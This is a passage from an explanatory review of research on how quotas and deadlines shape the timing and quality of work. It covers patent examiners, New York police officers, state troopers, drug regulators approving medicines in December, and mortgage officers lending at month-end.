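Most of the alternatives have trouble explaining the jump, because working from home doesn't make an examiner's cases harder or give her more close calls. The test is also the only one of Frakes and Wasserman's that bears on another possibility, that examiners spend too long on their first few applications and then run out of time. Overrunning would produce both the last-day spike and the weak rejections without any procrastination, although they estimate that examiners would have to spend about double the allotted time. There is no obvious reason for overrunning to start getting worse on the day an examiner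 starts working from home.

Frakes and Wasserman themselves raise the objection that home-working may change what people want to do with their time. An office worker can spend a spare half-hour gossiping or browsing the web, but someone at home can go skiing for the day, so she may want to bunch her work to free up whole days. They reply that this gives her no reason to bunch it on the last day of the fortnight. The reply is only partly convincing, because if she prefers her free days even slightly sooner, she will take them at the start and leave the work until the end.

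Examiners also chose when to apply to work from home. Someone might have started because she had just had a baby or moved far from the office, and either could disrupt her fortnightly work pattern without any change in supervision. Matching trends before the switch to home working can't rule out an event that happened at the same time as the switch.

After several years, home-workers' last-day share had also returned to its earlier level relative to other examiners, perhaps because they had become more disciplined. But the gap between rejection rates on the last day and on other days stayed wide and may have grown. Frakes and Wasserman take this as a sign that the tendency to rush became more permanent, though they note that the gap had arguably begun to widen before examiners began working from home.

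The test is also a poor measure of how much of the spike comes from poor self-control. Home-workers made about 11% of the first decisions in the sample, so an extra 7 points among them adds less than one point to the overall last-day share of 48%. The other 47 points were there with managers in the building. The jump shows that supervision affects when some examiners do their work, so self-control probably matters for others too, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

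Frakes and Wasserman offer an upper bound. If procrastination caused the entire spike, their model would require a present-bias parameter of nearly 50%, meaning that examiners give the future about half its proper weight. That is high but not absurd, since the earlier studies they cite estimate 10–50%. Their 2024 paper adds that saving close calls for the end and then rejecting them to gain time is a kind of mismanagement, because the examiner spends more time on the application than the office allots. An employer may agree, but anyone who wants to change the examiner's behaviour should know that she is being careful.

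### Fortnights that lose a day

Nakajima and colleagues used public holidays to look for present bias in the quality of decisions rather than their dates. A fortnight with a holiday has nine working days instead of ten, yet they found that examiners completed as many first decisions as usual, so the quota had apparently not shrunk. Losing a day should lower the quality of decisions by an examiner who spreads her work evenly, but hardly affect one who would have wasted the day anyway. Present-biased examiners should therefore make many weak first decisions in ordinary fortnights and few additional ones in short fortnights.

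The study covered 710 examiners in biotechnology and organic chemistry from 2001 to 2009, and counted a first decision as a failure if the examiner followed it with a second non-final rejection. On average, the odds of failure were only about 1% higher in fortnights shortened by a lost day. But the examiners who failed most often in ordinary fortnights were the least affected, as the theory predicts. If they had failed only because they lacked ability, the lost day should have hurt them more than the others.

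From this pattern, Nakajima and colleagues estimated a β for each examiner. The median was 0.60, and for about 70% of examiners the estimate was reliably below 1. Patents from examiners with the lowest β also tended to have longer delays, even in 2010 to 2018, after the period used for the estimates.

These numbers depend on the assumption that examiners carry no work from one fortnight to the next, although the office lets them catch up within the quarter. A simpler explanation for the same pattern could be that some examiners don't much care about quality. They would make many weak decisions and might barely react to losing a day, even without present bias. The result is still useful because it doesn't depend on submission dates, so examiners holding back finished work can't explain it.

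### Jobs where the work can run out

Pulling forward matters most where the worker can't control how many cases she gets. Frakes and Wasserman illustrate the problem with two studies of sales quotas, Oyer's *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998) and Larkin's *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), on business software. Sales can spike at the end of a period because salespeople manipulate prices to bring in orders that would otherwise have come early in the next one. The quiet weeks before the spike may reflect lower demand than the salespeople expected. An analyst who applied the even-spread benchmark to these figures would mistake a lack of customers for idleness.

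Asch (1990), in *Do Incentives Matter?*, found that US navy recruiters became more productive during a monitoring period of roughly a year. She thought they might be procrastinating, but she also suggested that they might work hard early on, build up a stock of candidates, and draw on it later to win particular rewards. In that case, the output at the end of the year would come from early effort rather than delayed work.

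Patent lawyers are a closer comparison to examiners, since they write the applications that examiners judge. Balasubramanian, Lee and Sivadasan found only modest spikes in filings on the last day of the month. They couldn't tell whether lawyers had delayed, or had spent longer than expected on earlier applications and then sped up to file some that would otherwise have gone out the next month. Their interviews supported the second explanation.

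Examiners rarely run out of new applications. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, reports in *Intellectual Property* that there were 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024 and about 527,000 new applications that year, or roughly 59 each. In 2024, Frakes and Wasserman wrote that more than a million applications were awaiting review, which is over 110 per examiner. An examiner who is behind on the last day therefore has plenty of cases available but has finished too few decisions. She can take another application from the queue and decide it, which is in a sense pulling forward, since she would otherwise have examined it in the next two-week period. But this doesn't explain how she fell behind.

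The argument is weaker for later rounds, where an examiner has to wait for the applicant to reply and can't control when the reply arrives. It also covers only honest work. Mortgaging, the practice that worried the inspector general, means submitting an incomplete decision, which brings forward the credit but not the work. An examiner can do that however long the queue is.

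## Working early instead: police officers and monthly numbers

New York police officers who stopped people on suspicion made more arrests early in the month than late. This may be because an officer who is short of arrests on the 30th has to hope she comes across an offence, whereas a patent examiner who is short of credit on the last day of a fortnight can take another application from the queue.

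Many people believe that officers write more tickets at the end of the month to make up their numbers. Jillian Snider, a former New York officer, recalls in McDowell News' *The Truth Behind Ticket Quotas* that people used to shout from their windows for everyone to move their cars because the month was ending. Cauley (2018), in *The Early Bird Gets the Worm*, quotes a similar account from Derick Waller, one of a group of New York officers who accused their department of using quotas. Waller said that officers still short of an arrest or a few summonses at the end of the month were pressured to go out and find something.

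### Why daily totals mislead

Charts of tickets by day of the month, like those in the press, are weak evidence of whether officers rush at the end of the month. Only seven months have a 31st, so a year's total for that date will be about 42% lower than the total for the 1st even if officers write the same number of tickets every day. Differences between weekdays can also distort the chart. In Cauley's New York data, a precinct makes about 3.3% of a month's arrests on an average day, and Wednesday's share is 1.9 percentage points higher than Monday's. Within a single year, the 13th can fall on a Wednesday three times and on a Monday only once. Arrests are also about 11.5% lower on holidays and the weekends next to them, and Christmas and New Year's Eve both come late in the month.

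Even a carefully adjusted total can hide a rush by some officers. Suppose that 20 officers must each write 20 summonses a month. Fifteen of them write 12 in the first half and 8 in the second, while the other five write 5 and then 15. The precinct's total falls from 205 to 195, about 5%, although a quarter of its officers have tripled their output. Waller's account could therefore be accurate even if the total falls.

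Holding back finished work is less of a problem in police records than in patent records, because an officer hands over a ticket when she writes it. Cauley adds that New York's crime-tracking system, CompStat, requires officers to enter arrests and summonses within a short time, so they can't easily save a surplus for the next month.

### Early arrests in New York

Cauley used records of the New York Police Department's "stop, question and frisk" programme, in which officers stopped pedestrians they suspected of a crime and then filled in a form. The data cover more than 5 million stops in 77 precincts from 2003 to 2016. About 6% of the stops ended in an arrest and another 6% in a summons, an order to appear in court.

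For each precinct and month, he calculated

share on day *d* = arrests on day *d* ÷ arrests in the whole month

and did the same for summonses and for stops that led to neither. The shares always add up to one, so a busy precinct or a quiet year can't distort the comparison. He then compared the first 14 days of the month with the last 14 and adjusted for weekday, holidays, weather, daylight and moonlight.

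| Police activity | Last 14 days compared with the first 14 |
|---|---|
| All arrests | 10.1% lower |
| Arrests for robbery, burglary and other theft | 4.9% lower |
| Arrests for violent crime | 3.9% lower |
| Arrests for drug offences | 13.6% lower |
| Summonses | 6.9% lower |
| Stops that led to neither | 3.3% lower |

This front-loading is mild. About 53 of every 100 arrests in the two fortnights came in the earlier one. Patent examiners, by comparison, completed nearly half of their first decisions on one working day out of ten.

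The size of the effect also depends on the years included. Recorded stops fell from 686,056 in 2011 to 33,983 in 2016, after lawsuits and public anger over the programme. When Cauley left out the years with few stops, the drop in arrests shrank by about a fifth, to roughly 8%, and the drop in stops that led to neither an arrest nor a summons shrank by about half. The drop in summonses barely changed, and the difference for violent crime was no longer distinguishable from chance. Cauley's method gives each month in each precinct equal weight, so a month with three arrests counts as much as one with a hundred.

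The records also omit much of police work. An officer who sees a crime and makes an arrest straight away doesn't have to fill in the form, and the programme didn't cover traffic tickets. Cauley's results therefore can't establish whether drivers are more likely to get tickets at the end of the month, but they do show that a monthly count can coincide with more work at the start of the period.

### Insurance against a bad month

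New York police officers report each month's activity to a supervisor by the second day of the next month, and the supervisor compares it with that of officers in similar jobs. Repeated poor results can lead to monitoring, a transfer or discipline. A good month brings no immediate reward, although a long run of them can help with promotion. The department has always denied setting quotas, but 89% of officers in a 2016 union survey believed that supervisors imposed them.

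Cauley's explanation is that an officer can choose how hard to look for offences but not how many she will find. If she waits and the last week is quiet, she falls short. Working early protects her against that, and once she has enough arrests and summonses she can ease off.

Suppose an officer needs one arrest in a month of 20 shifts, and has a 20% chance of making one on any shift when she looks hard. If she waits until the last five shifts, she fails with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. If she starts at once and stops as soon as she succeeds, she fails with a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Starting early takes about 4.9 shifts of hard work on average instead of 3.4, but it almost removes the risk of a reprimand. In about 90% of the months when she starts early and succeeds, she will make the arrest in the first ten shifts.

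If a police officer were certain to make an arrest on any shift when she worked hard, she could wait until the last shift of the month and lose nothing. A patent examiner with a full queue is closer to that position. Present bias would still tempt the officer to wait, but she would lose more by waiting than the examiner would.

Some officers may also work early because they like to get unpleasant things over with. Cauley mentions this possibility, which economists describe as a preference for sequences that improve over time. He can't separate it from insurance, because he analysed daily data by precinct, not by officer, and so could not check whether an officer slows down once she reaches her number.

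He looked for signs that officers made less effort late in the month. One test used the size of the people they stopped, on the theory that a large person is riskier to detain. In the last two weeks, a stop was 1.1% less likely to involve someone weighing at least 197 pounds and 2.8% less likely to involve someone weighing at least 228 pounds. It was also 2.6% less likely to involve someone at least 6 foot 4, but about as likely as before to involve someone at least 6 foot. These changes are small. The 1.1% drop, for example, lowered the share of people weighing at least 197 pounds among those stopped from 14.3% to about 14.1%. The differences suggest lower effort only if large people commit no more of their offences early in the month than other people do.

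Another test compared stops that officers chose to make with stops that followed radio calls, which are harder to ignore. Radio calls led to 18.5% of arrests in the first two weeks. That share rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the last two weeks, as expected if officers were making fewer arrests on their own initiative.

### Welfare payments and the supply of crime

Officers might also make more arrests early in the month because there is more crime then. In New York, recipients get food benefits over the first ten banking days of the month, federal disability and old-age support on the first business day, and cash assistance in two instalments, one in each half of the month. Other researchers have found that drug use rises when benefits arrive. Drug arrests also had the steepest decline in Cauley's data, so this explanation should be taken seriously.

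Theft arrests offer a partial test of whether arrests simply follow crime. People who run out of money late in the month might steal more then, and an earlier study by Foley found that financially motivated crime rises over the month in places that pay food benefits early. Theft arrests in New York should have risen too if they tracked crime, but they fell by 4.9%.

Cauley also split precincts by whether the share of households on benefits was above or below the city average. In the below-average precincts, the late-month drop in arrests was almost identical to the citywide drop, which is hard to explain if benefit payments cause the cycle. The results for drug arrests were less reassuring, because the drop was about 62% larger in precincts with many cash assistance recipients than in the others.

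The comparison is limited because people can buy drugs outside their own precinct. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out an overall arrest cycle a third stronger, or a third weaker, in the high-benefit precincts. Benefit payments probably explain part of the drug cycle, and reduced effort is the more convincing explanation for the rest. Cauley claims only that police effort drives the cycle "at least in part".

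### Officers who fall behind

Police officers in one Brooklyn precinct wrote traffic tickets early in the month instead of rushing at the end. Auerbach (2017), in *Does the New York City Police Department Rely on Quotas?*, analysed the parking and moving violations that officers recorded in 2014 and 2015 in Precinct 81, where Officer Adrian Schoolcraft had secretly taped supervisors demanding set numbers of tickets. Under the department's evaluation system, supervisors reviewed each officer's output on the 7th, 14th and 21st of the month and gave a rating at the end of the month.

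Officers wrote 6% more tickets per day from the 15th onwards than in the first two weeks of the month. Collisions per day stayed the same, which suggests that drivers hadn't become more reckless or more numerous. Auerbach attributed the whole rise to officers who had written fewer tickets than their peers in the previous review period. He called this a "ticket race", in which supervisors push officers who are behind to catch up and those ahead can slow down.

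He also warned that regression to the mean could create this pattern even if officers weren't reacting to anything. Suppose every officer writes five tickets a week on average, and luck decides whether a particular week brings two or eight. Officers who wrote two last week will write about five this week, a rise of 150%, without trying any harder. Those who wrote eight will also write about five, so they will seem to slow down by more than a third.

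Another problem is that the program Auerbach published with the paper classes all officers as level with or ahead of their peers in the first seven days of each month, because there is no earlier review period in that month to compare. Tickets from officers who are "behind" can therefore count on only seven days in the first half of the month, but on about 16 in the second half. Their total would more than double even if everyone kept the same pace, so the claim that they account for the entire rise deserves little weight.

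Auerbach then fitted a statistical model that gave each officer a separate baseline and adjusted for the weekday, holidays, the month and the number of crashes. After these adjustments, the differences among the four review periods were small enough to be due to chance, so even the 6% rise is doubtful evidence of a monthly rush. Rates were higher in March, June and September. Auerbach notes that managers rate supervisors at the end of each quarter, which may lead supervisors to press officers harder. The rate was lower in December, which also ends a quarter, but December is a holiday month and in 2014 included an alleged slowdown by officers. Patent examiners' spikes were also taller at the end of a quarter, though in their case the examiner's own total is at stake.

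In a second version of the model, he replaced the four periods with how far each officer was ahead of or behind her peers. An officer who was five tickets behind in one period wrote tickets at about 10% above the average rate in the next. One who was level with her peers wrote 20% below the average rate, and one who was five ahead wrote 30% below it. The separate baselines make regression to the mean a less likely explanation. Absences could still produce some of the pattern because, in the data, an officer counts as available on every day of any month in which she wrote a ticket. An officer who took a week off would fall behind and then appear to speed up when she returned.

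If the race is real, it can coexist with Cauley's findings, perhaps because tickets are easier to produce on demand than arrests. An officer who is behind on tickets can nearly always find a double-parked car, the most common offence in the ticket data, and catch up in an afternoon, so there is less reason to build up a reserve. This is only a conjecture, since the two studies also differ in their years and places, which could explain the contrast instead.

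### Highway patrols and the middle of the month

In *The Effect of Police Quota Laws*, Edwards and Rushin (2024) assembled records of millions of traffic stops by state highway patrols. Four of the states, Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee, restricted ticket quotas between 2010 and 2015, and six others had no formal ban. Edwards and Rushin also examined about 4 million pedestrian stops in New York City from 2004 to 2022.

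Edwards told McDowell News that tickets tended to peak near the middle of the month when a quota was in place and stayed fairly level without one. He took this as evidence against the rumour of an end-of-month rush. He didn't say how high the peak was, so it is hard to judge how much quotas affect the timing.

Cauley's account doesn't quite predict a mid-month peak, because an officer who wanted insurance would start on the 1st. Perhaps troopers begin slowly, become nervous around the 10th and relax once they are safe. Different troopers may also speed up at different times. The legal comparison is also only a rough guide, because a patrol may have no quota in a state that allows them, or an unofficial one in a state that forbids them.

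### What troopers neglect

A numerical target can distort an officer's work even if it barely changes the daily totals. Reeves (2024), in *Multitasking, Incentives, and Police Officer Behavior*, studied the Washington State Patrol from 2010 to 2018. Its troopers enforce traffic law, attend crashes, help stranded drivers and write reports. The patrol generally expected them to record eight to ten violations per shift, depending on the location. It averaged the figure over the month, so a trooper could make up for a slow day later in the same month.

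Reeves followed troopers who moved between locations and found that a target one violation per shift higher led to about half a violation more per shift. To separate the pressure of the target from differences in local traffic, he compared troopers who narrowly missed their target with others who narrowly met it. Luck should largely decide which of these troopers missed, so the two groups should be alike except that one has a miss on the record.

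Troopers who had just missed the target were 3.2 percentage points more likely to meet it the following month. The gap was 4.8 points for those at risk of a second miss in a row. The count resets each month, but some of the pressure evidently carries over.

Reeves also checked whether unusually many troopers finished just above the line and found no sign of it. Troopers apparently can't control their totals precisely, which supports Cauley's premise that police output is uncertain. Patent examiners have much finer control, and in the early 2000s most tenured ones finished the year just above the threshold for a bonus.

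The additional violations were mostly minor ones, such as problems with licences, equipment or paperwork. Troopers who had just missed the target also cited more violations per stop, and there is weaker evidence that this increase affected minority drivers more. Troopers can easily add minor offences once a car has stopped, but citing them probably does less for road safety than catching speeding drivers.

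Attending a crash takes time a trooper could spend working toward her target. Troopers who had just missed their target were no less likely to receive crash assignments, but they went back to patrol sooner. They were also 1.4 percentage points, or about 4%, more likely to file the crash report more than a week after the crash. This estimate is less secure than the others because it uses the average difference between the two groups instead of the jump at the cutoff.

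A late report can hold up an insurance payment to the victim. Reeves estimates that a trooper would have to spend three to seven extra hours on enforcement to make up for one delay, if the enforcement prevented a minor crash. He concludes that trading timely reports for more enforcement is roughly neutral or slightly harmful to the public.

He does find something like an end-of-month effect in how troopers divide their time. He compared troopers who had just attended a crash with colleagues on the same shift in the same location who had not. Troopers who had narrowly missed the previous month's target favoured enforcement throughout the month. Those who had narrowly met it leaned further towards enforcement as the end of the month approached, probably because they had fewer shifts left to recover the time lost to the crash. Troopers who had comfortably beaten the target changed little. The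 popular belief may be right about officers who are close to the target, though they are too few to make a visible spike in the totals.

The additional tickets may also have been weaker. Counties where troopers put more emphasis on enforcement had higher rates of dismissed traffic cases, but Reeves couldn't link individual tickets to court results, and those counties may differ in other ways.

### Laws against police quotas

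At least 26 states and Washington, D.C., now have laws against police quotas, according to a count by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, reported in McDowell News. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, also counts 26 states, 25 with bans that cover local police and one with a ban that covers only state agencies. The number has been rising. Edwards and Rushin counted at least 22 in 2024, and Ohio passed a ban in 2025, according to Land Line's *Ticket quotas outlawed in Midwestern state* (2025). Such laws have support from both parties. In *Police Quotas*, Ossei-Owusu (2021) links quotas to racial profiling and to policing for revenue, and notes that legal scholars had mostly ignored the bans.

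The laws define quotas differently. Under the Iowa Code's *Quotas on citations prohibited* (2026), an agency may not even indirectly suggest that an officer should issue a certain number of citations per day, week, month, quarter or year. Illinois also stopped agencies from comparing officers by the number of tickets they wrote, according to Police Magazine's *Illinois Tosses Ticket Quotas* (2014).

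Many of these laws leave room for targets that count something other than citations. Connecticut has banned citation quotas since 1991, but the statute's definition doesn't mention traffic stops, and Inside Investigator obtained text messages in which a state police sergeant urged troopers to make at least 18 stops in a day. An Illinois legislator who used to be a police officer told McDowell News that departments there press for "contacts", meaning stops that may not end in a ticket. In Maryland, a commander offered state troopers candy bars for making more traffic stops.

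New York is the clearest example of how a "performance goal" can replace a quota. The state strengthened its ban in August 2010, after Schoolcraft's recordings became public, and extended it to pedestrian stops. Edwards and Rushin describe a memorandum in which the police department's chief of patrol then told supervisors that the law barred only specific numerical targets and punishment for missing them. Later guidance still called for supervisors to judge officers by their summonses, stops and arrests. In 2013, in a lawsuit over stop and frisk, the federal judge Shira Scheindlin wrote that she could hardly see a difference between such goals and a quota. Recorded pedestrian stops had peaked in 2011, the year after the ban was extended to them.

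Edwards and Rushin found little sign that the New York law reduced stops. In the four states that restricted ticket quotas, highway patrols issued slightly more citations per month after the bans, and slightly more per stop. Vehicle searches also turned up contraband more often, so the quality of the work may have improved. Edwards's description of the daily pattern suggests that ticketing also became more even across the month. If so, the quotas may have affected the timing of tickets more than their number.

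They suggest that the laws are too narrow and that officers can rarely enforce them in court. Some agencies also circulate each officer's figures internally, which encourages competition. That could be more demanding than a quota, because an officer who must write 20 tickets can stop at 20, while one who must keep up with her colleagues doesn't know how many will be enough. Edwards and Rushin therefore recommend that states ban agencies from circulating officers' figures internally, as New Jersey has done.

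Police chiefs object that such rules make it hard to deal with officers who do nothing. The Central Ohio Chiefs Association warned that a supervisor who spoke to an officer about making no arrests all year could be accused of imposing a quota.

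## Approving in a hurry: drug regulators and loan officers

Drug regulators approve unusually many medicines in December and at the end of each month, and loan officers lend unusually large sums in the last few days of the month. Approvals from those periods tend to turn out somewhat worse than others. Applicants object when a hurried patent examiner writes a weak rejection, but nobody objects to a hasty approval, because the company or borrower got what they asked for. The harm comes later, to patients or to the bank and its guarantors.

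Researchers can judge loan approvals more easily than drug approvals. Many loan officers have an explicit monthly volume target, and a borrower either repays or doesn't. Drug regulators have no approval quota, and researchers have to judge a medicine's safety largely from reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers.

### Approvals in December and at month-end

A company that wants to sell a new medicine applies to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A team of doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists reviews the application, which can run to 100,000 pages. If they approve the medicine, they also decide which patients may take it, at what dose and with what warnings. The FDA receives 100 to 150 such applications a year and approves about 60% of them.

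*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea from 1980 to 2014. Regulators made 18.64% of these approvals in December, which has 8.5% of the days in the year.

In the United States, December accounted for 15.07% of the year's drug approvals, while the other months averaged 7.7% each. American regulators therefore approved nearly twice as many drugs in December as in a typical month. Cohen and colleagues report this gap of about 7 percentage points as "7.35%", which a reader could easily mistake for a 7% increase. In the other countries, December's share was 21.06%, nearly three times that of a typical month.

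The month-end surge in drug approvals is probably larger than Cohen and colleagues' wording suggests. They write that American regulators approved 45.5% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in other periods, and that regulators elsewhere approved 50.5% more. Their regressions imply that these figures are shares of the month's total. They divide each month into three blocks, the last running from the 21st to the end. The 3,312 American approvals average 2.5 per block, and the regression estimates 1.37 more approvals in the last block than in each of the other two. That gives about 3.4 approvals in the last block and 2.05 in each of the others, so the last block holds 45.5% of the month's approvals. The same calculation for the other countries gives 50.5%.

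If approvals were spread evenly, about 34% would fall in the last third of the month. On this reading, approvals in that third were about two-thirds higher than in either of the others for American regulators, and about twice as high for regulators elsewhere.

### Clearing desks without a quota

Cohen and colleagues found no agency that judges its reviewers by how many drugs they approve in a calendar year. The agencies do set target times for each application. The FDA aims to decide a regular application within about ten months and a priority one within six. The European agency's targets are 210 and 150 days, and Japan's are 360 and 270. None of these targets gives reviewers a reason to favour December. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so reviewers who wanted to improve the annual total would rush in that month.

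Cohen and colleagues prefer the explanation of "desk-clearing", in which reviewers rush to meet informal deadlines so that they can begin the next period with nothing pending. To hurry, a review team can bring meetings forward, make site visits less thorough, or decide against calling an outside advisory panel. It can also spend less time on the label, which it usually writes at the end of the review. So a rush can do harm even when the medicine deserves approval, because the team may set an unsafe dose or fail to warn about a dangerous combination with another drug.

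Cohen and colleagues report that regulators approve especially many drugs in December when they have approved few earlier in the year. Their evidence for this is weak because they measure December approvals as a share of the year's total. That share rises when the earlier months were slow, even if regulators approve the usual number of drugs in December.

Regulators could also finish a review by rejecting the drug, but Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why haste leads to approvals instead. The press and politicians count approvals, and the head of the FDA publicised a record number in December 2018. A company protests at once when regulators reject its drug, and patients may join in, but the harm from an unsafe drug can take years to emerge, and nobody sees the injuries that a rejection prevented. These motives are plausible, but Cohen and colleagues could not test them because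 they had no dates for rejections. They therefore can't say whether regulators also reject more drugs in December, or whether any drug approved that month would have failed a slower review.

### Holidays that only some countries keep

Most countries in the sample share the end of the calendar year, so something worldwide could cause the December surge, such as drug companies planning their launches around that date. Holidays that differ by country help to rule this out.

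In the week before Thanksgiving, in late November, American regulators approved about 50% more drugs than in an ordinary week outside December, while regulators in other countries approved fewer than usual. Before Lunar New Year, approvals rose in China, Japan and South Korea and fell in the United States and Europe. A worldwide cause would have shifted approvals in the same weeks everywhere, so at least part of the timing must have a local cause.

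The Asian rise is only weakly significant, perhaps because of the choice of countries. Cohen and colleagues count Japan among the places that celebrate Lunar New Year, although Japan moved its New Year to 1 January in the nineteenth century. Including it should make a real effect look smaller. A more serious limit is that companies keep the same holidays as their regulators. An American firm may press for an answer before Thanksgiving, and the approval dates would look the same as if the reviewer had wanted to finish by then.

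### Reports of harm

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the drugs approved in these surges were less safe by counting adverse-effect reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send to regulators about suspected harms. They had these reports only for the United States and the European Union. They compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, and measured how the number of reports varied with the approval date. The table converts their estimates from logarithms into approximate percentages.

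| Date of approval | Reports per drug, United States | Reports per drug, European Union |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% more | 18% more |
| Last third of any month | 24% more | 8% more |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% more | 27% fewer |

Among American drugs, those approved in December also had about 24% more reports involving a death, after adjustments for market size.

These are counts, and a safe drug that millions of people take can collect more reports than a dangerous one that few people take. If companies pushed hardest to get their likely bestsellers out by the new year, December drugs would look riskier without being so. Cohen and colleagues adjusted the American figures for the number of prescriptions recorded in a national survey, and the December excess grew to about 41%. The adjustment helps, but it is coarse. It sorts drugs into ten groups by sales, and drugs that couldn't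 be matched to the survey get only a marker for missing data. Time on the market should make December drugs look safer, because a drug approved in December has had less time to gather reports than one approved the previous January.

The drugs approved in December may also differ from the rest. Reviewers may leave their most difficult cases until the end of the year, as patent examiners may do with borderline applications. December drugs were no more likely than others to be chemically new or the first to act on a particular target in the body, and they had not spent unusually long under review. The American drugs approved at month-end were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be chemically new, though that could be chance. None of these measures captures how ambiguous the trial results were, and ambiguous results might both slow a decision and predict problems later.

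Another possibility is that companies with doubtful drugs time their applications to reach a busy, distracted reviewer. A company hoping for a December decision would submit a regular application in February or a priority one in June. Cohen and colleagues found no bulge in applications due in December. They estimated that the drugs due then had about 12% fewer adverse reports, but the margin of error extends to 30% more.

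American regulators don't speed up before Lunar New Year, so the drugs they approve that week should be as safe as any others. But in the American data, those drugs had about two-thirds more reports of both deaths and serious effects than other drugs. Both differences are statistically significant, although the difference in total reports is not. A rush can't explain this, so the estimates for a single week of the year are probably less reliable than they look. American regulators approved only about 85 drugs in the weeks before Thanksgiving over 36 years, and a few drugs with many reports could produce the very large excess of reports for that week. A drug that treats several diseases also appears several times in the data, which can make chance differences look more certain.

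The December and month-end estimates involve many more drugs and are more credible, but the margin of error for the main American December figure still runs from roughly zero to 50%. The busiest Decembers provide some support, since each drug approved in December had about 10% more reports when the month's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher. A modest increase in harm seems most likely, though the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the surge itself.

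### From reports to deaths

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review costs between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure comes from a short calculation:

1. Regulators approve 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has about 1,200 adverse-effect reports.
2. An excess of 20% means about 18,500 additional reports.
3. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths.

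At $885,000 per life, a low value that the authors take from government compensation payments, the loss is about $1.2 billion a year.

The count of 77 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The sample contains about 1,525 December approvals, or some 44 a year, even including the Asian countries. Perhaps a drug counts more than once if several European countries approve it. With 44 drugs, the same calculation gives about 800 deaths. The true number could be smaller still, because a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible, or larger, because many harms go unreported.

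The calculation leaves out the benefits to patients who get a useful drug sooner. If regulators are generally too cautious, a laxer review might help more people than it harms. Cohen and colleagues concede this but point out that it would be a reason to relax the standard all year. They suggest spreading approvals out or reviewing the year-end ones again.

### The ten-month clock and the FDA's reply

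An older dispute concerns the FDA's formal deadlines. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and the agency commits to finishing them on time. The number of decisions spikes when applications are exactly six and ten months old.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before their deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted a drug as having such problems if regulators withdrew it or added a "black box", the most severe warning on an American label.

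The FDA disputed this immediately. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that the agency's own database of approval times differed from Carpenter's, and that Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, all FDA employees, challenged the findings in a letter the journal published that July.

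KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* that Carpenter accepted that the FDA had found mistakes, but said the agency's records contained errors too. He corrected the data, added more recent drugs and published new figures, which Fierce Pharma compares with the old ones in *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

| Drugs with a withdrawal or black-box warning | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
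|---|---|---|
| Original figures, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected figures, which cover approvals from 1993 to 2005, are the ones to cite. In those figures, the risk near the deadline was about three times as high as at other times, compared with nearly five times in the original figures.

These percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 among the others, so a dispute over a few approval dates could decide the result. If three of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 12% and 6%, a gap that chance could plausibly explain.

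A larger study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before the deadline and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables, which could affect both the timing of a decision and a drug's safety, and that the data still contained clear errors. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper by Schick and others as challenging the original finding.

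Confounding by selection is a serious objection. If reviewers spend all the available time only on doubtful drugs, those approved at the deadline will be riskier even if nobody hurried. Adjusting for the type of disease or the priority of the application solves this only if they capture what made the drug doubtful. Researchers also can't rely on near-random assignment, as they do with patents, because too few new drugs arrive at a time to compare large numbers of similar ones. The pile-up of approvals before the deadline is well established, but researchers still dispute whether it makes drugs less safe.

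### Mortgage officers at the end of the month

Unlike drug regulators, loan officers have explicit targets. A mortgage officer finds borrowers, helps them assemble their applications and takes the file through the lender's checks. One sample contract requires at least three loans, or $600,000 of lending, every month. An officer with only two loans by the 28th has a reason to get a third one through before the month ends.

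Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers' decisions*, examined the daily output of mortgage officers with a minimum monthly quota at an American commercial bank. The officers greatly increased their output towards the end of the month, partly by processing applications faster and partly by approving some marginal applications. Borrowers whose loans came through on the last working day of the month were more likely to fall behind on their payments.

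A link between date and performance could still reflect differences between borrowers. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), Agarwal and Ben-David study an experiment in which a bank moved some loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. They report that the change raised the number of loans by 31%, their average size by 15% and the default rate by 28%. They attribute the poor performance to lax approval and aggressive terms, and it was more common among loans made at the end of the month. Because the bank changed how it paid officers, this is stronger evidence that the incentive lowered standards than a comparison of dates would be.

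Borrowers have their own reasons to prefer the end of the month, so the officers' quotas can't account for the whole surge. When borrowers sign a mortgage at closing, they usually pay interest for the rest of that month. On a $300,000 loan at 6%, that is about $49 a day, so closing on the 30th instead of the 1st reduces the cash due by more than $1,400. Leases also tend to end with the month. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found that borrowers who stood to save more interest were more likely to close at the end of the month.

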